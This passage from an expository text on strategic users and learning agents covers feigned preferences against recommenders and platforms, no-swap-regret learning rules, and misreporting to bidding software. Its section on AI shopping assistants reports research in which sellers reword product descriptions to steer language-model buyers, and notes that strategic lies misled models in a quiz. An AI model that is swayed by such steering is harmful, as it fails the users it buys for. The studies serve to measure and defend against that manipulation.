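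Yu and Chen argue that a user who sees only her own payoffs cannot do this, and that her best strategy is then to respond myopically. But she could still try different ways of responding and see where the agent settles. In this example she has four plans, because she can give either of two responses to each of the agent's two actions, and only one plan gets her more than 0.1. The number of plans grows very fast, so with ten actions and five responses to each, she would have almost ten million.

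Birmpas and colleagues assume that the user already knows the agent's payoffs. A referee of their paper objected in 2020 that the time needed to learn how to deceive the agent can grow exponentially. They replied that it would not always do so. The chair who summed up the reviews called the objection valid but still recommended the paper.

Three years later, Chen and colleagues found a much faster way to learn. Their user starts without knowing the agent's payoffs. She presents the agent with one set of false preferences after another and checks whether a particular outcome is its best reply to each. For example, to learn which action gives the agent the highest payoff when she gives a certain response, she acts as though that response were always best for her. In the platform game, she would open an account that never leaves. The push rate would rise to 1, showing her that the platform profits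 from pushing. If two outcomes are both the agent's best reply to the same false preferences, she knows that both give it the same payoff.

She can compute her best pretence in polynomial time with polynomially many queries like these. The result assumes that the agent takes each false identity for a new user, and that she can ask about a particular outcome when several are tied. Chen and colleagues leave the case where she can't choose which tied outcome to ask about as an open problem.

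Each query takes time that the query count leaves out, because the agent has to learn the new act before its reply is informative. In the platform game, bisection needs seven visits to find a limit to within 0.01. A user with 50 queries would need 350 visits from 50 accounts, and an agent that recognised her device might link the accounts. The referee's worry therefore still applies to a user who has one account and faces an agent that learns slowly.

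People often know roughly what an agent is optimizing for, such as a sale or more viewing time. They have more trouble finding out what it earns when they refuse, such as the advertiser's 0.3, and that amount determines how far they can push the agent. A user who doesn't know it is safer pretending only modestly. If she acts as though leaving were worth 0.6, she gets 0.6 whether or not the advertiser pays. If she acts as though it were worth 0.9, she gets either 0.9 or 0.2, depending on whether the advertiser pays.

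### People against learning programs

So far we have assumed that the user calculates perfectly. In *Rage Against the Machines*, Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2008) tested how well ordinary people do against programs that learn. A person and a program each ran a firm and chose how much to produce in each of 40 rounds. If the two firms together produced *Q* units, each earned 108 − *Q* for every unit it made. Of the 681 people who played at least once, most played online for a place on a high-score list, and 50 played in a laboratory for money. They knew they were facing a computer but not how it made its decisions.

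If both sides respond to each other myopically, they end up at 36 units and earn 1,296 each. A player who always makes 54 units does better against a program that best-responds. The program drops to 27 units and earns 729, while the player earns 1,458.

To keep the program at 27 units, the player has to keep producing 54. She could earn 1,640 in the next round, 182 more than she earns at 54, by cutting her output to 41, but the program would then produce more. By staying at 54, she gives up that 182 every round and behaves like a firm for which high output is always best, even though hers is not such a firm.

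Dürsch and colleagues counted someone as a leader if she made at least 50 units in at least 36 of the 40 rounds.

| Program | How it chose its output | First-time players who led | Repeat players who led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | Best reply to the player's last choice | 19% | 32% |
| Fictitious play | Best reply to all the player's past choices | 13% | 11% |
| Trial and error | Kept going in whichever direction had raised profit | 14% | 25% |
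| Reinforcement learning | Favoured quantities that had paid well | 15% | 14% |
| Imitation | Copied whichever firm had earned more in the last round | 15% | 11% |

The most successful player against the best-response program made 55 units in all 40 rounds. A player needs more patience against fictitious play, which averages over the whole record. Suppose a player makes 36 units for ten rounds and 54 for the next ten. Ignoring its initial guesses, the fictitious-play program then predicts 45 units and makes 31.5, while the best-response program would have dropped to 27 after a single round of 54. As with bisection, the player does better by starting the act early.

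Dürsch and colleagues say people exploited a program when they earned much more than it did, which happened with every program except imitation. But against best response, fictitious play, and trial and error, first-time players averaged slightly less than the 1,296 they would have earned if both sides had responded myopically. They held down the programs' earnings without raising their own. Repeat players did average more than 1,296 against best response and fictitious play, but online players chose whether to come back and could pick the same opponent again, so some of the improvement may reflect who returned.

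Of the 100 highest-scoring players, 52 had played against the reinforcement learning program, as had nine of the top ten. Their scores owed a lot to luck, because the program chose at random and sometimes got stuck at low quantities.

Nearly all players did badly against the imitating program. When a player makes 54 units and the program 27, the player earns more, so the program copies her and makes 54 too. The price then falls so far that neither firm earns anything. Players averaged less than half of what they earned against the three programs whose output they had held down, and even the best player earned less than 1,296. A threat works by making one of the agent's actions unprofitable, but the imitating program never estimates how the player will respond to its output, so she has no estimate to distort. Some players found a better approach with practice. Among those who played against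 the program again, 16 per cent began with low quantities for it to copy, compared with 1 per cent of first-time players.

These figures come from a working paper. The published version of *Rage against the machines* reports the same overall pattern, in which people exploited every program except imitation.

### Users who train their recommendations

People also adapt their behaviour to recommenders. The experiment in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* gave 750 participants a custom music player. In the first session, they behaved as they would on their usual service. Before the second, each read one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned their tastes. The researchers controlled the songs, so differences in behaviour had to come from what people believed about the algorithm.

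Participants who read that the algorithm mainly watched likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as participants who read that it mainly watched listening time. Half of the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, and they behaved differently from the other half on almost every measure. This suggests that people were trying to improve what they would hear later, not just following the researchers' hints. The effect wasn't limited to the most active participants, and it also appeared among older people, who might be expected to be less aware of the algorithm.

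Nearly half said in a survey that they do this on real services. (Cen and colleagues, citing the experiment, say over half.) Some ignore songs they like so that the service won't play too many similar ones. Others use private browsing or keep separate accounts for different moods. Users of some platforms also organise campaigns to shape recommendations together, according to *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025).

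The experiment shows that people adapt, but it did not measure whether they get better recommendations as a result. Much of what they do is meant less to mislead the agent than to teach it what they really like. In Cen and colleagues' model, this can help a platform whose interests are close enough to the user's, by giving it cues it would otherwise miss.

The same behaviour makes the platform's records less useful for other purposes. A driver who cancels low-paying rides because cancelling carries no penalty might accept them under a different rule, so the platform can't use the old record to predict what she would do then. In the model, a platform can do worse by adding types to its list of possible users, which would normally improve its predictions. The user knows the list and chooses her behaviour to suit it, so a longer list changes what she does.

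If a user successfully imitates a different kind of user, a recommender will choose items for that kind of user instead of for her. The platform game doesn't have this drawback, because its neutral results are equally good for any user. With a recommender, she should therefore pretend only where her interests conflict with the agent's. For example, she could refuse every video that starts automatically but still rate films honestly.

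Users with unusual tastes have the most reason to exaggerate them. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* cites a model by Haupt and colleagues in which strategic users play up their differences from people with other tastes, and minorities are particularly affected. For example, suppose 90 per cent of listeners are pop fans, who finish nine in ten pop songs, and the rest are jazz fans, who finish six in ten. If a jazz fan hears five pop songs and finishes the three she enjoys, the service will estimate only about a 35 per cent chance that she is a jazz fan. If she skips one of those three, the estimate rises to 76 per cent. Pop fans don't need to skip songs they enjoy, because the service starts by assuming a 90 per cent chance that any listener is a pop fan.

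For some people, acting as a different user means following their own better judgement. In Shirali's model, the deliberate part of the user does this by refusing a video that the impulsive part would go on watching. Suppose she watches a tempting video for 20 minutes once she starts it, and a useful one for 10. An agent that maximises viewing time will choose tempting videos unless she starts them less than half the time. In general, the probability that she starts a tempting video must be below the useful video's viewing time divided by the tempting one's. Each time she refuses, she misses whatever she would have enjoyed.

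Shirali measures the burden on the user by how far ahead she has to look for acting as a different kind of user to be worthwhile. Suppose a tempting video is worth 1 to her and a useful one 3, and the agent switches to useful videos after she refuses six tempting ones. She gives up 6 in total, then gains 2 on each later video, so she comes out ahead only on the tenth. If she looks only five videos ahead, she will accept whatever the agent offers, and it will keep offering tempting videos. Shirali proves that every type of user has a critical horizon. Users who look further ahead than this can steer the agent towards their interests, while the agent steers the rest towards its own. The horizon can be long, and it depends on other users, because those who enjoy the tempting videos make it harder for her to stand out.

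A way to signal disapproval at a small loss to the user can shorten the horizon considerably. If six presses of a button had the same effect as six refusals, and each press reduced her payoff by 0.1, she could keep watching in the meantime and would be ahead at the first useful video, the seventh overall. But the agent has to respond to the signal, and YouTube's "not interested" button, a real control of this kind, did little for Mozilla's volunteers.

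## Choosing a learning rule that the agent cannot exploit

Pretence takes planning, and many users don't plan. They try things, remember roughly how well each worked, and do more of what worked well. Software that bids or shops for a user often does the same with a formula. Some learners of this kind let an agent earn more than its Stackelberg value, as mentioned in the first section. A learning rule that keeps a different kind of record prevents this.

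### How an agent exploits an ordinary learner

The standard example comes from *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019), and Hartline uses it in his review. In each round, the agent plays Up or Down, and the learner (the user or the user's software) plays Left, Mid or Right. Each cell gives the agent's payoff, then the learner's.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
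| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The agent gains only when it plays Down and the learner plays Right. But a learner that expected Down would play Mid, and the agent would lose 2.

Suppose the agent commits to playing Up with probability *p*. The learner then gets 1.1*p* − 1 from Left, 1 − 2*p* from Mid and 0 from Right.

| Probability of Up | Learner's best response | Agent's average payoff |
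|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Mid | −2 |
| 0.5 to 0.909 | Right | 2 − 4*p*, so at most 0 |
| Above 0.909 | Left | 0 |

The agent's Stackelberg value is therefore 0. Now suppose the two play 1,000 rounds, and the agent plays Up for the first 500 and Down for the last 500. After each round, the learner adds up what each action would have earned so far and next plays the one with the highest total. It starts with Left and switches to Right once Left has lost its lead.

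| After round | Left's total | Mid's total | Right's total | Learner's next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | |

The learner plays Left for 550 rounds and Right for 450. The agent earns nothing from the first 550 rounds and 2 from each of the rest, for a total of 900, or 0.9 a round. The learner gains 50 in the first half, loses it in the next 50 rounds, and earns nothing after that, so its total is 0. No single action played throughout would have earned more, so the learner has no regret. Yet for the last 450 rounds it played Right against an agent that always played Down, when Mid would have earned it 1 each time. Mid's record was so bad after the 500 rounds of Up that it took the whole second half to recover.

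Deng and colleagues prove that this works against every mean-based learner, one that almost always plays the action with the best total so far. Formally, in a game of *T* rounds, such a learner gives probability at most γ to any action whose total is more than γ*T* behind another's, and γ shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer. Exponential Weights, the method described in the first section, is mean-based. It shifts probability between actions gradually, so the agent earns less in a short game. If each point raises an action's weight by about 10 per cent, the same plan earns the agent about 0.73 a round.

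Unlike the agent's 900 points in this game, its gains in some other games come at the learner's expense. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) cites an earlier result about a bidder who uses a mean-based rule in repeated auctions. A seller who knows the rule can vary the auction over time so that the bidder pays as much as she gains from winning.

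### Swap regret

Ordinary regret misses the mistake in the last 450 rounds because it compares the learner only with one action used throughout. Swap regret allows a separate substitute for each action. Let *a*(*t*) be the learner's action in round *t*, let *u*(*t*, *a*) be what action *a* would have paid in that round, and let *f* be a rule that names a substitute for every action (possibly the action itself). Then

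swap regret = max over *f* of Σ [*u*(*t*, *f*(*a*(*t*))) − *u*(*t*, *a*(*t*))],

where the sum runs over all rounds. In the example, no substitute would have improved on Left in the 550 rounds where the learner played it. Replacing Right with Mid would have gained 1 in each of the other 450 rounds. The swap regret is 450, or 0.45 a round. A no-swap-regret learner is one whose swap regret per round shrinks towards zero whatever the payoffs. (Regulators could use the same measure to test sellers' pricing algorithms.)

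A person can apply the idea without a formula. If she changed shops because the old one raised its prices, she should compare the new shop with the alternatives over the weeks since she switched, because the sellers may have behaved differently before then.

For software, Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour found a way to turn any ordinary no-regret method into a no-swap-regret one. Hartline describes it for a learner that sees every action's payoff after each round:

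1. Run one copy of the ordinary method for each action. With three actions there are three copies, one each for Left, Mid and Right.
2. At the start of a round, ask every copy for its recommended probabilities. Write the recommendation of the copy for action *a* as row *a* of a table *Q*.
3. Find probabilities *p* that the table leaves unchanged, so that *p* = *pQ*. At least one such set always exists.
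4. Draw the action from *p*.
5. Multiply the round's payoffs by *p*(*a*) and give the result to the copy for action *a*.

In the platform game, the user stays or leaves. Suppose the copy for staying assigns probability 0.9 to staying, and the copy for leaving assigns probability 0.3 to staying. The learner should then stay with probability 0.75, because 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75.

Step 3 ensures that drawing an action directly from *p* gives each action the same probability as using *p* to pick a copy and then following that copy's recommendation. The regret of the copy for Right therefore covers exactly the share of play that went to Right. If that regret is low, replacing Right with any other single action would not have done much better. Summed over all *k* actions, the swap regret is at most *k* times the regret of one copy.

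Suppose the agent uses the same plan against an idealised version, in which each copy recommends the action that has done best on that copy's own record. After round 550 the copy for Left recommends Right, as before. But the copy for Right has almost no record, so a single round of Down puts Mid ahead. From round 552 the learner plays Mid, and the agent loses 2 a round until the end. Over the whole game, the plan loses about 0.9 a round on average instead of earning 0.9. Copies that run Exponential Weights would react more slowly, but they would still move to Mid well before the mean-based learner does.

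### Why low swap regret caps the agent's gain

Deng and colleagues prove that an agent facing a no-swap-regret learner cannot average more than its Stackelberg value in the long run, however it varies its play. The proof groups the rounds by the action the learner chose.

Across all the rounds in which the learner played Right, the agent played Up and Down in some proportion. Suppose first that Right was a best response to that mixture. Then the agent could have committed to the mixture from the start, the learner would have answered with Right, and the agent would have earned the same average payoff as in those rounds. That average therefore can't exceed the agent's Stackelberg value.

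If Right was not a best response to the mixture, some other action would have given the learner a higher payoff in those rounds, and the difference counts as swap regret. A learner with little swap regret can't have lost much by playing Right. The same argument applies to Left and Mid, and averaging over the three groups gives the result.

Hartline puts a number on "much". If the learner's swap regret is *r* a round and the agent's Stackelberg value is *V*, then

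agent's average payoff ≤ *V* + *Cr*,

where *C* is a constant that depends on the game. In the example *C* is 2. For Right to be within *r* of the learner's best response, 1 − 2*p* can be at most *r*, and the agent's payoff of 2 − 4*p* is then at most 2*r*. The mean-based learner had a swap regret of 0.45, so the agent could earn at most 0.9, which is exactly what it did earn.

An ordinary no-regret learner gives the same protection in some games, such as constant-sum games, where the two payoffs always add up to the same number. Any extra point for the agent is one less for the learner, so the learner's regret limits the agent's gain.

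The other case is a learner with only two actions. It can swap by using the first action throughout, using the second throughout, or exchanging the two. The gain from exchanging them is the sum of the gains from the other two swaps, so low ordinary regret implies low swap regret.

The platform game is such a case, because the user can only stay or leave. Suppose she always picks the option with the highest total payoff so far, and the platform is neutral for 200 visits and then pushes for 800. Staying has a total of 200 after the neutral visits and gains nothing more. Leaving gains 0.2 on every visit, so it catches up only at visit 1,000, and she stays throughout. The platform earns 800, or 0.8 a visit, which is its Stackelberg value. If it starts pushing after 150 visits, she leaves from visit 751 and it earns only 600. Real services usually give users more than two options, such as buying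 now, waiting, buying elsewhere or cancelling, and the choice of learning rule then starts to matter.

Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, show how to compute the most an agent could earn against any no-regret learner, including badly chosen ones. For the game above, this maximum is about 1.05 a round, so a no-regret learner can let the agent earn even more than the mean-based one did.

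### A cap on the agent, not a promise to the user

The guarantee limits the agent's payoff but tells us much less about the user's. In the example, the agent can earn its Stackelberg value of 0 by always playing Up, which gives the learner 0.1 a round, or by mixing Up and Down equally, which gives the learner 0. The exploited learner also ended with 0, so switching to a no-swap-regret rule might lower the agent's payoff by 0.9 a round without raising the user's.

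In the platform game, a user who responds truthfully gets only 0.2, however low her swap regret. But she can combine the learning rule with pretence. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* proves that a learner can keep its swap regret low while pretending well enough to make the agent abandon its Stackelberg strategy.

A no-swap-regret learner can also be easier for an agent to learn about through experiments. In a game constructed by Brown and colleagues, an agent that doesn't know the learner's payoffs can find its own Stackelberg strategy in a number of rounds that grows polynomially with the number of actions, whereas against a mean-based learner the number grows exponentially. The payoff totals from earlier rounds that make a mean-based learner exploitable also delay its responses, which makes experiments on it harder to interpret.

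No-swap-regret learning is not necessarily the best choice for both sides. Brown and colleagues show that in almost every game without a pure Nash equilibrium (a pair of fixed actions that neither side would gain by leaving alone), at least one of two no-swap-regret learners would do significantly better by committing to its Stackelberg strategy. A user who can work out a good strategy to commit to therefore has reason to do that instead of learning.

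Even so, there is a good case for no-swap-regret rules when the user knows little about the agent. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* compares rules by what they earn against every possible agent, assuming the agent knows the rule and plans against it. One rule dominates another if it does at least as well against all agents and clearly better against some. No rule dominates a no-swap-regret rule, but in some games another rule dominates Exponential Weights. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also show that all no-swap-regret rules let an agent bring about the same set of long-run outcomes, so a user can choose among them by speed alone.

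### Where the protection is weak or unwanted

Slow learning is a serious problem. For a refined version of the Blum–Mansour method, Hartline bounds swap regret after *n* rounds by 2*h*√(*k* ln *k* / *n*), where *k* is the number of actions and *h* is the range of the payoffs. In the three-action game, this bound is 0.23 after 1,000 rounds, so the agent could still be earning up to 0.46 a round. To bring the agent's limit down to 0.02, the learner needs about 530,000 rounds. These are worst-case figures, but few people make the same choice a thousand times, let alone half a million. Software that makes one kind of choice for many customers could make it that often.

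Some games are much worse. Hartline's example has two actions on each side, and the version here sets its small payoff at 0.01.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | agent 1, learner 0 | agent 0, learner 0.01 |
| Down | agent 0, learner 0 | agent 0, learner 0 |

If the agent ever plays Up, the learner's best response is Right, so the Stackelberg value is 0. But the learner loses only 0.01 by playing Left against Up, while the agent gains 1. With a swap regret of 0.005 a round, the learner could be giving the agent 0.5 a round. A learner tuned to payoffs of up to 1 would need about 5.5 million rounds before the bound limited the agent's gain to 0.1. Something similar could happen when a shopper gains little by learning quickly because she barely cares which of two similar products she buys, but the shop earns a large commission on one of them.

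Low swap regret no longer prevents exploitation when users have private information. A shopper, for example, usually knows what a product is worth to her today, so her strategy is a plan that covers every value she might have. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) defines a stricter measure, profile swap regret, and proves that keeping it low is both necessary and sufficient to prevent exploitation.

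An agent that faces several learners can also exploit them together. In an example from *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026), the agent and two learners each choose 0 or 1. Each learner gains by matching the agent, and the agent gains when the learners differ from each other. If both learners knew that the agent favored 1, both would choose 1 and the agent would get nothing. But two Blum–Mansour learners that see the same history use the same probabilities and draw their actions separately. When those probabilities are near a half, the learners differ about half the time, so the agent gains from the pair even though each learner has no swap regret.

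In other cases the user may want to be exploitable. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* cites work on contracts in which both the employer and the worker gain when the worker uses an exploitable rule. The same happens in the three-action game if we change the payoffs slightly, so that the agent earns 0.05 when it plays Up against Left and the learner gets an extra point whenever the agent plays Down. The extra point doesn't depend on the learner's action, so it doesn't change how the learner plays.

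| | Agent's average | Learner's average |
|---|---|---|
| Agent commits to its best strategy, always Up | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Agent plays Up 500 times, then Down 500 times, against a mean-based learner | 0.925 | 0.5 |

A no-swap-regret rule would deprive both sides of the second outcome. A user with some idea of the agent's objective can try for a compromise. The best no-regret rule in *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, in effect gives each likely type of opponent its own long-run pattern of play, and switches to a no-swap-regret rule if the opponent departs from that pattern.

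Perhaps a user could rely on the agent's best plan being too hard to find. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (October 2026) study an agent that knows both sides' payoffs and the learner's exact rule. They prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can always find a sequence of actions whose payoff per round is within a certain fixed amount of the best possible. This holds for a broad class of mean-based learners, including Exponential Weights, even if the agent can randomise.

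The proof concerns nearly optimal plans in specially built games whose number of actions can grow with the number of rounds. In the three-action game, the agent only needs to switch once from Up to Down. An agent with a fairly good plan can still do a user a lot of harm, so the result offers users little reassurance. In zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, planning is easy because the agent just best-responds to the learner's current probabilities in every round.

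*Noise Shapes the Surplus* (2026), by the same researchers, tests whether errors in the learner's memory might protect it. The researchers add random errors, hidden from the agent, to the learner's running totals in zero-sum games. Under fairly general conditions, an agent that sticks to one strategy gains at most a fixed total above what it could guarantee itself. An agent that varies its play to suit the learner's rule can gain more. With a common choice of learning rate, its extra gain grows at least in proportion to √*T*, provided that the agent can profit from the learner's average long-run response.

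Over 10,000 rounds, √*T* is 100, so the extra gain is about 0.01 per round, up to a constant factor. The gain is small because the game is zero-sum, not because the learner's memory is unreliable. These results give no reason to expect forgetfulness to help in games like the three-action one, where the agent's gain can grow in proportion to *T*.

Uncertainty about when the game will end may help more. The noise paper cites research on contracts in which such uncertainty reduced the exploiting side's advantage. The three-action game shows why, since the agent would have gained nothing from its 500 rounds of preparation if the learner had quit after round 550.

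### Telling the user's own software the truth

A user who hands her choices to software still has to tell it what she wants. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) shows that telling it the truth is often a mistake when the other side's software learns too.

In their clearest example, two firms choose quantities *q*₁ and *q*₂ to produce. The price is 1 − *q*₁ − *q*₂, and each unit costs 0.5 to make. Each firm's owner tells a no-regret program what a unit costs, and the programs then play each other until their average behaviour settles.

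| Costs the owners report | Output of each firm | Price | True profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report 0.5 | 0.167 and 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.028 and 0.028 |
| First reports 0.375, second 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.031 and 0.016 |
| Both report 0.4 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.02 and 0.02 |

The first owner understates its cost, which makes its program produce too much. Overproducing would normally lower the owner's profit, but the rival's program learns to produce less, and the first owner ends up better off. The people who made 54 units a round in the duopoly experiment did the same thing by hand. A no-regret program won't do this on its own, because it treats the other side's behaviour as given and never punishes or rewards it.

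In the last row, both owners misreport strategically. Reporting 0.4 is each owner's best choice given what the other reports, and both earn less than if they had told the truth. Customers gain because the price falls. The effect on the owners depends on the game. In a version of matching pennies, where the two sides want opposite things, either owner can gain by misreporting alone, but if both misreport, they earn exactly what they would have earned by being honest. In another of the games, both owners earn more when they both misreport than when they are both honest.

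A user can have reason to lie to her software even when one of her actions is best whatever the others do. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that she does whenever her Stackelberg outcome differs from the outcome of honest reports, provided she has enough freedom in what she can report. They also describe a companion study of auctions in which learning programs do the bidding. There, users gain by misreporting to their programs in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, but prefer to be honest in first-price ones. Economists usually recommend second-price auctions because, when people bid for themselves, they have no reason to misstate what an item is worth to them.

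A user facing a platform that searches for the best push rate could tell her software that leaving is worth 0.9 when it is really worth 0.2. The software would then refuse high push rates consistently and without tiring, which is the hardest part of pretending for a person. She would still need to know how far she could move the platform, and she would need software that serves her interests. Kolumbus and Nisan note that advertising platforms often supply the bidding program themselves, which might serve the auctioneer better than the advertiser.

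### AI shopping assistants

AI assistants that shop for people take instructions in ordinary language and don't follow a rule with a known bound on regret, so we need experiments to find out whether they protect the user. Strategic lies misled the language models in the team quiz described earlier, which is discouraging.

Researchers have since built simulated markets to study shopping itself. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports that AI buyers' choices follow systematic patterns that sellers could exploit. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash chooses among eight products in a mock shop. The researchers run 200 trials with the products in random positions to measure each product's market share. A second model, acting for one seller, is given the page and the market shares and rewrites that seller's product description to appeal to the AI buyer. It isn't allowed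 to invent features. The researchers then repeat the 200 trials and compare the shares.

This is a good test of steering because only the wording changes, but it is less good at finding small effects. By the sample-size formula used earlier for testing push rates, 200 trials on each side could reliably detect a gain only if a product's market share rose from 12.5 per cent to at least about 23 per cent. A real seller with thousands of orders a day could find and keep much smaller improvements.

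Other simulations let more of the market respond to the assistant:

- In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), a platform decides how much sellers' bids count in its ranking, and six sellers decide how heavily to manipulate their descriptions. One AI assistant, standing for a whole population of shoppers, chooses among their products over 20,000 rounds. The title refers to firms at different levels of a market working together without an agreement.
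- *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) has AI sellers that know the true quality of their goods and AI buyers that see only the price, the advertised quality, the seller's reputation and whether there is a warrant. Buyers discover the quality after paying and remember it. By changing the market's rules and keeping the rest fixed, the researchers can examine whether sellers deceive because they are able to or because it pays.
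- *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) comes closer to negotiation. Assistants for customers who want a meal deal with software that represents restaurants and makes them proposals. The experiments examine malicious tactics, the number of restaurants an assistant considers, and whether it favours proposals because of the order in which they arrive.

*Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) presents AI buyers with the same total price split into fees in different ways, and calculates what sellers earn and buyers keep when sellers choose their pricing strategically. An assistant might find the cheaper offer more often than a person would and still leave its user no better off, if sellers raise prices or choose the fee formats it handles worst, and tests of accuracy alone would miss this. The sellers here optimise against estimated payoffs and don't learn as they go, so the study can't show how quickly real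 sellers would adapt.

A no-swap-regret rule could help an assistant only with choices that it makes repeatedly from a fixed list and can score afterwards, such as where to order the weekly groceries. Most purchases that people would ask a shopping assistant to help with, such as a sofa or a flight, happen too rarely for that. For those purchases, the assistant's behaviour comes from its training and is the same for every user. A seller that finds wording that makes the assistant more likely to choose its product can use it on all users at once, including people whose behaviour the seller has never observed.

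## How the agent can adapt to users who understand it

Agent designers can read the same research as users. If enough users pretend or refuse, a designer has reason to stop trusting their answers. A no-swap-regret learning rule remains just as effective when that happens, because its cap on the agent's earnings already allows for an agent that knows the rule. Pretence is more vulnerable because it works only if the agent accepts false answers and acts on them soon enough for the user to benefit, and a designer can change both.

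### Deciding in advance how to treat each type

*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) studies games in which the agent is a defender guarding targets and the user is an attacker. In its example, the defender has one guard for two targets, A and B, and loses 1 if an attack succeeds. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on A and 1 from a successful attack on B. If the attack fails, both sides get 0.

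As in the ranger and poacher example, the defender guards A three quarters of the time against an honest attacker, and half the time against one who acts as though both targets were worth 1. An attacker who pretends this and then attacks A raises his payoff from 0.75 to 1.5 and the defender's loss from 0.25 to 0.5.

Gan and colleagues proved the earlier result that an attacker can always do best with a lie that leads the defender to a maximin strategy. Here the maximin strategy is the equal split, which the defender could have chosen without learning anything about the attacker.

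They suggest that the defender change what it does with the answer. Suppose it meets an attacker who seems to value both targets equally, and it guards A 50 per cent of the time but B only 49 per cent. Someone who really valued them equally would now attack B, so a pretender must also attack B, which earns him 0.51. He would have earned 0.75 by being honest.

| Attacker's real values | Defender trusts what it learns | Defender adjusts its response |
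|---|---|---|
| A worth 3, B worth 1 | −0.50 (he pretends) | −0.25 (he is honest) |
| Both worth 1 | −0.50 | −0.51 |

Gan and colleagues call such a plan a policy. It fixes in advance what the defender will do for each attacker type it might learn, and the attacker, who knows the policy, chooses which type to imitate. The defender is again a Stackelberg leader, but it now commits to how it will use information, not just to a patrol.

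The policy in the table covers only two types. If the attacker could imitate any type, he might act as though A were worth 1.1. A defender that had adjusted its response only for equal values would guard A 52 per cent of the time, and he would earn about 1.43 by attacking A. So the defender has to plan its responses to all the types together.

To compare policies, Gan and colleagues first shift the payoffs so that none is negative. For each attacker type, they then divide what the defender earns by what it would have earned if that type had been honest. The policy's score is the lowest of these ratios. In the example, after adding 1 to the defender's payoffs, trusting the attacker scores 0.5/0.75, or 0.67, and the adjusted policy scores 0.49/0.5, or 0.98.

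The algorithm for finding the best policy starts with a ratio to aim for, such as 0.9, which means the defender earns at least 90 per cent of what it would earn if each type were honest. It goes through the types in order, beginning with those the defender would earn most from if they were honest. For each type, it works out how much protection every target needs for the defender to reach that ratio without any earlier type gaining by imitating this one. If the finished policy misses the ratio, no policy can reach it, and the algorithm tries a lower one. The resulting policy gives every type a reason to be honest.

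The running time grows only polynomially in security games, but Chen and colleagues point out that finding even an approximately optimal policy is NP-hard in general Stackelberg games.

The algorithm also needs a finite list of types. For longer or unknown lists, Gan and colleagues propose a rougher method that keeps the strategy the defender has learned but randomises which target is attacked. Where the imitated type would be indifferent between several targets, the defender picks one at random, favouring those where an attack would hurt the defender least, and steers the attacker there by guarding that target very slightly less. An honest attacker doesn't mind which of these targets he gets, but a pretender does, and he can no longer count on getting the one he wants. In the two-target example, a pretender who acts as though both targets were worth 1 would now average 1 instead of 1.5.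 He would still gain by lying, since he would get only 0.75 by being honest.

Gan and colleagues tested these policies on randomly generated games, typically with 100 attacker types. When the types were purely random, the defender lost very little by ignoring pretence. When the researchers always included a type whose goals were the exact opposite of the defender's, trusting defenders did much worse, because every attacker had reason to imitate that type. The best policy then recovered much of the loss, sometimes nearly all of it, and the random method usually did better than trusting but worse than the best policy. A designer therefore gains more from planning for pretence when the agent's list includes a type worth imitating.

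A platform has fewer options than a defender. In the platform game, every user prefers a lower push rate, whatever leaving is worth to her. If the platform offers a rate of 0.1 to people who seem to value leaving at 0.9, everyone will soon act as if they value it that much. The platform could instead push every user on 80 per cent of visits and ignore refusals.

Suppose a share *s* of users value leaving at 0.2 and the rest value it at 0.9. If everyone in the first group successfully pretends to be in the second, the platform earns 0.1 a visit. If it instead ignores refusals and charges a fixed rate of 0.8, the second group leaves, because they really do have a good alternative, and the platform earns an average of 0.8*s* a visit. Ignoring refusals is therefore better for the platform if more than one user in eight belongs to the first group, and the pretenders then go back to getting 0.2.

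All of this depends on users expecting the platform to keep to its policy. Gan and colleagues assume that the attacker learns the defender's policy from experience or that the defender announces it. If a platform lowers its push rate whenever refusals reduce its income, users learn to refuse.

### Waiting before acting on an answer

A designer can also keep the agent's rule for choosing actions but delay its response to users' answers. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, consider a learner that ignores the most recent *D* rounds. (The "non-myopic agents" of the title are what we call strategic users.) A false answer then makes the user worse off today and can't benefit her until *D* rounds later.

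Take a new user whom the platform tests with a push rate of 0.5. By leaving, she gets 0.2 instead of 0.5, so the false answer costs her 0.3. To keep the example simple, suppose this one refusal is enough to convince the platform that leaving is worth 0.9 to her. Once the platform acts on it, she earns 0.9 a visit instead of 0.2, a gain of 0.7. Suppose also that she discounts the future by 0.9 a visit, so that a point on the next visit is worth 0.9 of a point now. This would fit someone with a one in ten chance of giving up the service after each visit. The lie is then worth

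0.7 × 0.9ᴰ / (1 − 0.9) = 7 × 0.9ᴰ.

| Delay in visits | Value of the lie today | Cost of the lie |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.30 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 2.44 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
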